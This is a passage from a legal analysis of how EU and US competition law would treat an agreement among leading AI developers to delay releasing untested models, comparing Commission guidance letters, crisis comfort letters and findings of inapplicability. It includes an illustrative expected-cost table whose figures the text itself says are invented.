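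The agreement's legal position also depends on how many developers join. If only three join, with 60% of sales, others can still release untested models, which preserves competition but reduces the safety benefit. An agreement among all six leading developers, with 95% of sales, would probably do more for safety, but it might eliminate competition to release the most capable models first, in which case Article 101(3) could not exempt it.

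### The risk of waiting together

The Commission took six to seven months to issue its 2025 letters. A developer that releases a major model every four months would have at least one ready before the Commission replied.

If all three developers held those models back in the meantime, an authority could treat this as a concerted practice. Each would have to decide its release dates alone and keep records showing that it did. The contract should also state that it takes effect only once the Commission issues a favourable letter.

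The developers might be releasing risky models while arguing to the Commission that it is dangerous to release them without a shared evaluation. A developer that is worried about a particular model should hold it back on its own and say so publicly, without discussing the decision with the other two.

### Who could bring about a finding of inapplicability

Firms cannot apply for a finding, so someone else has to push for one. Von der Leyen could do so to carry out her promise of support. The AI Office could supply the technical evidence, much as the health department helped the competition department in 2020. But Ribera's officials would have to prepare the decision.

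The Commission reads Article 10 narrowly, as a tool for keeping national authorities consistent. On that reading, the developers would have the best chance of a finding if one authority began to investigate their agreement and others disagreed with it, though few companies would want an investigation for that purpose. The investigating authority could also require the Commission to put the case on the Advisory Committee's agenda under Article 14 of the Council regulation.

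A national court hearing a dispute about the contract could also involve the Commission by asking for its opinion under Article 15. An opinion is not a finding and would not bind the court, but the request might lead the Commission to decide that the question needs a formal answer.

The procedure would take at least six weeks, because third parties get a month to comment and the Advisory Committee normally needs 14 days' notice of a meeting. In practice, a first decision of this kind could easily take more than a year, which would give smaller developers and business customers time to organise their objections.

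The Commission has never used Article 10, and it seems unlikely to start by approving an untested agreement between leading firms to delay their products. The developers would have a better case after a year or two under a guidance letter, because they could then show how long the evaluations took, what dangers emerged, and whether customers had suffered.

### How far a crisis framework would fit

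Some features of the 2020 framework would suit AI. The Commission could host the developers' talks, keep the minutes and let an outside body collect each company's data, as it did for hospital medicines. The AI Office could confirm that a danger was real, as the European Medicines Agency helped to do for shortages. The planned discussion between the EU and the major developers would be a good place to start.

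The European Commission relied on increased production when it cleared the medicines project, but an agreement to delay risky models would reduce output. The Commission would need to write a new condition, for instance that the delay is necessary to prevent serious harm that a public authority has identified.

The contract also has no end date. For medicines, the Commission could check hospital supplies to find out when the risk of shortages had passed. No similar measure would show that the risk from advanced models was over, since each new model might bring a new danger.

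A crisis letter would fit much better if the agreement dealt with one specific danger. Suppose a test reveals that a new type of model can design a pathogen that existing vaccines do not stop. The three developers ask to hold back models of that type for 60 days while they build a safeguard. The delay is short, and the Commission could ask scientists to check the claim. If it had a framework ready, it might answer within days, as it did in 2020.

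### The routes compared

| | Guidance letter | Crisis comfort letter | Finding of inapplicability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission fine | Very unlikely for applicants that rely on the letter in good faith | Very unlikely while the crisis lasts | Almost impossible while the facts stay the same |
| National fine | Less likely | Less likely | Removed under Article 101 |
| Unenforceable contract | Remains, though a court may give weight to the reasoning | Remains, with little reasoning for a court to consider | Removed unless the facts change or the EU courts annul the finding |
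| Damages claim in the EU | Remains, though a court may give weight to the reasoning | Remains | Removed on the same conditions |
| Change of mind | The Commission may revoke the letter or depart from it | Likely once the crisis eases | Limited, but new facts could justify a new decision |
| Lawsuit in the US | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| Can the developers ask for it? | Yes | Only if the Commission adopts a framework | No |
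| Likely wait | About seven months | Days, once a framework exists | Probably more than a year |

### Exposure in American courts

The September lawsuit is before a federal court in northern California. Its four plaintiffs want to represent everyone in the country who pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, according to Huamani. They accept that any company may slow down on its own. They seek treble damages (three times the loss they prove) and an order to stop the coordination.

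A letter from the Commission would be a weak defence in a US antitrust case. In *Hartford Fire Insurance v California* (1993), the US Supreme Court let American antitrust claims go ahead against London reinsurers, although they said British law allowed their conduct. The Court saw no conflict between the two countries' laws because the reinsurers could have obeyed both. A guidance letter or a finding of inapplicability would permit the developers to delay a model but not require them to, so they too could obey both laws.

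Safety might not be a defence either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous work, and the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the argument. One antitrust expert surveyed by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce thought the Court had arguably ruled out weighing harm to competition against other kinds of benefit. The AI developers could try to distinguish their case by arguing that a tested model is a better product, which is a benefit to competition itself.

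The experts most often opposed an exemption but welcomed official guidance, such as a business review letter, in which the US Department of Justice states whether it intends to challenge a plan. The developers could ask for a letter while their request in Brussels was pending. The letter would reduce the risk of a challenge by the department, but it would not prevent private lawsuits. A broader exemption looks unlikely, since the Trump administration dismissed the companies' exemption request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

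### An exposure sum for a firm with €40 billion turnover

If one of the three developers has a worldwide turnover of €40 billion, the Commission could fine it up to €4 billion. A fine that large is improbable, and the firm has other losses to consider. It could estimate its total expected loss by multiplying each possible loss by its probability and adding the results.

All the losses and probabilities in this table are invented. The loss from an unenforceable contract is the sales the firm gives up by waiting while a rival releases early. The American figure assumes damages of €500 million, which the court then trebles.

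| Risk | Loss | No reassurance | Guidance letter | Crisis comfort letter | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission fine | €1,000m | 10%: €100m | 1%: €10m | 2%: €20m | 0 |
| National fine | €300m | 4%: €12m | 2%: €6m | 3%: €9m | 0 |
| Unenforceable contract | €500m | 15%: €75m | 12%: €60m | 15%: €75m | 0 |
| Damages claims in the EU | €600m | 8%: €48m | 6%: €36m | 8%: €48m | 0 |
| Change of mind | €200m | 10%: €20m | 8%: €16m | 15%: €30m | 3%: €6m |
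| Damages in the US | €1,500m | 10%: €150m | 10%: €150m | 10%: €150m | 10%: €150m |
| Expected cost | | €405m | €278m | €332m | €156m |

On these figures, a guidance letter reduces the expected cost by €127 million, or 31%. Most of the reduction, €90 million, comes from the lower chance of a Commission fine. A finding removes almost all of the European exposure and reduces the total by 61%. The zeros in that column are slightly too low, because the EU courts could annul a finding. The American term is the same in every column, and with a guidance letter it makes up more than half of the remaining expected cost.

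A letter is worth much less if a large Commission fine was already unlikely. The Commission said in 2009 that it imposes no more than symbolic fines on firms facing genuine legal uncertainty. A firm that believed this might put the chance of a large fine at 2% instead of 10%. If a letter still removed nine-tenths of that risk, it would reduce the expected cost by only €55 million, from €325 million to €270 million.

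The averages also do not show the worst outcome. A board that could not accept even a small chance of a €4 billion fine might value the letter at much more than €127 million.

For firms that have already begun to cooperate, the calculation should include the risk of asking for a letter. Suppose a refusal raised the chance of a Commission fine from 10% to 15%, because the Commission would have the firms' documents. The expected cost would rise from €405 million to €455 million. If *q* is the chance of getting a letter, asking is worthwhile when 278*q* + 455(1 − *q*) is less than 405, which means *q* must be above about 28%. The developers in the example have not signed anything, so they could abandon the plan after a refusal and would risk much less by asking.

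### Whether a letter would be enough

A letter would deal with the risk that probably alarms boards most, and it would make national authorities less likely to act. If a customer sued in a national court, the Commission could submit observations on its own initiative under Article 15 of Regulation 1/2003, explaining why it had found the agreement lawful.

The lack of an enforceable contract may matter less for a promise to delay a release than for other promises. Releases are public, so if one developer releases early, the other two know the same day and can release their own models. A court judgment two years later would not restore the delay. The developers most need confidence that the others will wait, and a contract gives them only part of that.

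Private claims are the main weakness. A customer might obtain an internal email in which an executive welcomes the delay because a product is behind schedule. A party to the agreement might also sue, because the Court of Justice held in 2001 that a party to a prohibited contract can claim damages from the other side, although national law may bar the claim if the claimant bears significant responsibility for the breach. Three equal partners would probably fall under that exception, but a small developer that had joined on terms it could not negotiate might not.

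Publishing the letter is a smaller problem. Rivals would learn from it roughly how long the three have to wait, which might help an outsider time its own release. Claimants would also get an official summary of the agreement. But developers that want credit for a safety agreement will announce it themselves. The American complaint contains no internal documents, as Stan points out, and relies on executives' public statements and press reports.

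AI develops quickly, so the Commission's power to depart from a letter is a bigger problem for AI developers than it was for carmakers or ports. Suppose only the best model in the world exceeds the agreed capability level when the developers apply in January. By the time the letter arrives in August, ordinary models may exceed it too, and the agreement would then delay far more products than the Commission had considered. That could be a material change in the facts, so even if nobody broke a promise or changed a policy, the letter might lose much of its value within a year.

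A letter is probably enough for the shared evaluation, and the developers may not need one. A letter about the promise to hold models back would reassure a firm that mainly fears the Commission, but not one that mainly fears lawsuits from its customers. The developers can reduce both fears by changing the agreement.

### Changes that would make the agreement safer

**A narrower scope** would help most. The three could replace the general capability level with a specific danger, such as real help in making a biological weapon, measured by named tests. They would then delay fewer models and could link each delay to a harm. The letter would also stay accurate for longer, because help with a weapon remains dangerous even when more models can give it. But the agreement would not cover dangers that nobody had thought to test for.

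They should also limit the length of each delay. For example, the agreement could let the developer release the model if the evaluator has not reported within 45 days. This would halve the original three months and prevent a slow evaluator from keeping a product off the market. But a developer could then release a model that nobody had finished testing, so the evaluator would need enough staff to meet the deadline.

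An independent evaluator should choose the tests and the pass mark, because each developer has a reason to prefer tests that its own model will pass and a rival's will fail. The evaluator's records would also help the developers claim the exemption. They would show which models failed and what their developers then fixed, which is much better evidence than a general claim that a delay prevented a disaster. The developers would still be responsible if the agreement restricted competition, even though the evaluator chose the tests.

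**An expiry date** would give the agreement one of the features the Commission relied on in 2020. A two-year term, with a review by the evaluator after one year, would be more practical than a 12-month term. If the Commission took seven months to assess each renewal, developers with a 12-month term would have to apply again only five months after the first letter. The contract should also let any developer leave at short notice. This would weaken the commitment, but the developers would give up less than it appears because a court might not enforce the contract anyway.

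The three should consider applying through an association. The Commission's notice treats associations of firms as possible applicants. In 2020, Medicines for Europe made its request on behalf of its members and other manufacturers that might join later. A similar request could help a fourth developer that signed the agreement in 2028, although it is uncertain whether the promise on fines would cover a company that joined after the association applied.

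**Contact with national authorities** should run alongside the confidential talks in Brussels, because going to a national authority first, as the carmakers did, would be too slow. The developers should keep the national talks informal, since a formal procedure might count as pending proceedings and block their request in Brussels. The Commission says national guidance is most suitable for practices largely limited to one member state. National officials may therefore prefer to leave the answer to the Commission when a model goes on sale across the EU on the same day. The developers should still find out early whether any national authority objects.

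Unlike any form of reassurance from the EU, these changes also make the agreement easier to defend in an American court. If they halved all the probabilities in the first column of the exposure sum, they would reduce the expected cost by about €203 million, compared with €127 million for a guidance letter. This estimate is invented, like the others, but the developers would be right to work on the agreement before the letter.

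### A legal duty to delay

If the law required the three developers to wait, they would not need an agreement. The leading case on conduct that the law requires is the Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities and French Republic v Ladbroke Racing Ltd* (1997). Ladbroke, a British bookmaker, had complained about the organisation that held exclusive rights to take off-course bets on French horse races, and about the racecourse companies behind it. The Commission rejected part of the complaint without first deciding whether the French legislation was compatible with EU law, and the appeal was about whether it could do so (Cosmas, 1997, *Opinion of Mr Advocate General Cosmas*).

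The Court explained that Article 101 applies only to anti-competitive conduct that firms engage in on their own initiative, which is why the defence for firms that obey a law is so narrow. If the law leaves firms some room to compete, they remain responsible for any agreement that restricts competition further.

The developers could not use this defence today, because Article 55 of the AI Act lets each developer decide how to manage its models' risks and when to release them. A joint promise to wait would therefore still be the developers' own choice. According to Constantin, the EU left Article 55 unchanged when it simplified the Act in 2026.

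The Act may nevertheless offer a better way to reach the same result. Before the Commission restricts a model's release, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers commitments in that dialogue, the Commission can make them binding. Each of the three developers could separately commit not to release a model with a certain dangerous ability until it had passed an evaluation. Once these commitments were binding, the Commission could enforce them without any contract between the rivals. The developers would have to prepare their offers independently, since an agreement on what to offer could itself breach Article 101. The Commission would also need evidence of a systemic risk in each developer's case.

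A general duty in EU legislation would bind every developer that sells in the EU, including those that oppose a slowdown. Companies that waited would no longer lose sales to rivals that refused to join them, at least in Europe. One expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce survey preferred advance regulation to an antitrust exemption, arguing that the major developers had shown that their incentives did not lead them to protect the public. But new legislation would take years, and AI progress might soon overtake the standard it set.

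A single member state could act faster, but it could not simply order companies to form a cartel. René Joliet, a judge at the Court of Justice, traced this limit to *INNO v ATAB*, in which the Court held that member states must not undermine the effectiveness of the EU competition rules. In a 2003 case about Italian match producers, the Court added that a national competition authority must disregard a national law that requires firms to breach those rules. The authority cannot punish firms for having obeyed the law, but it can punish them for what they do after its decision to disregard the law becomes final. A national law that required every developer to pass a public safety test would be much less vulnerable to legal challenge than one that required developers to agree among themselves.

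European legislation would not fully solve the American problem either. Felstead points out that a legally required pause does not violate US antitrust law, but an EU duty would apply only to releases in the EU. If the three also held a model back from American customers, they would be doing so voluntarily, and those customers could still sue. If they released it in the United States on schedule, they would avoid that claim, but people could still misuse the model there.
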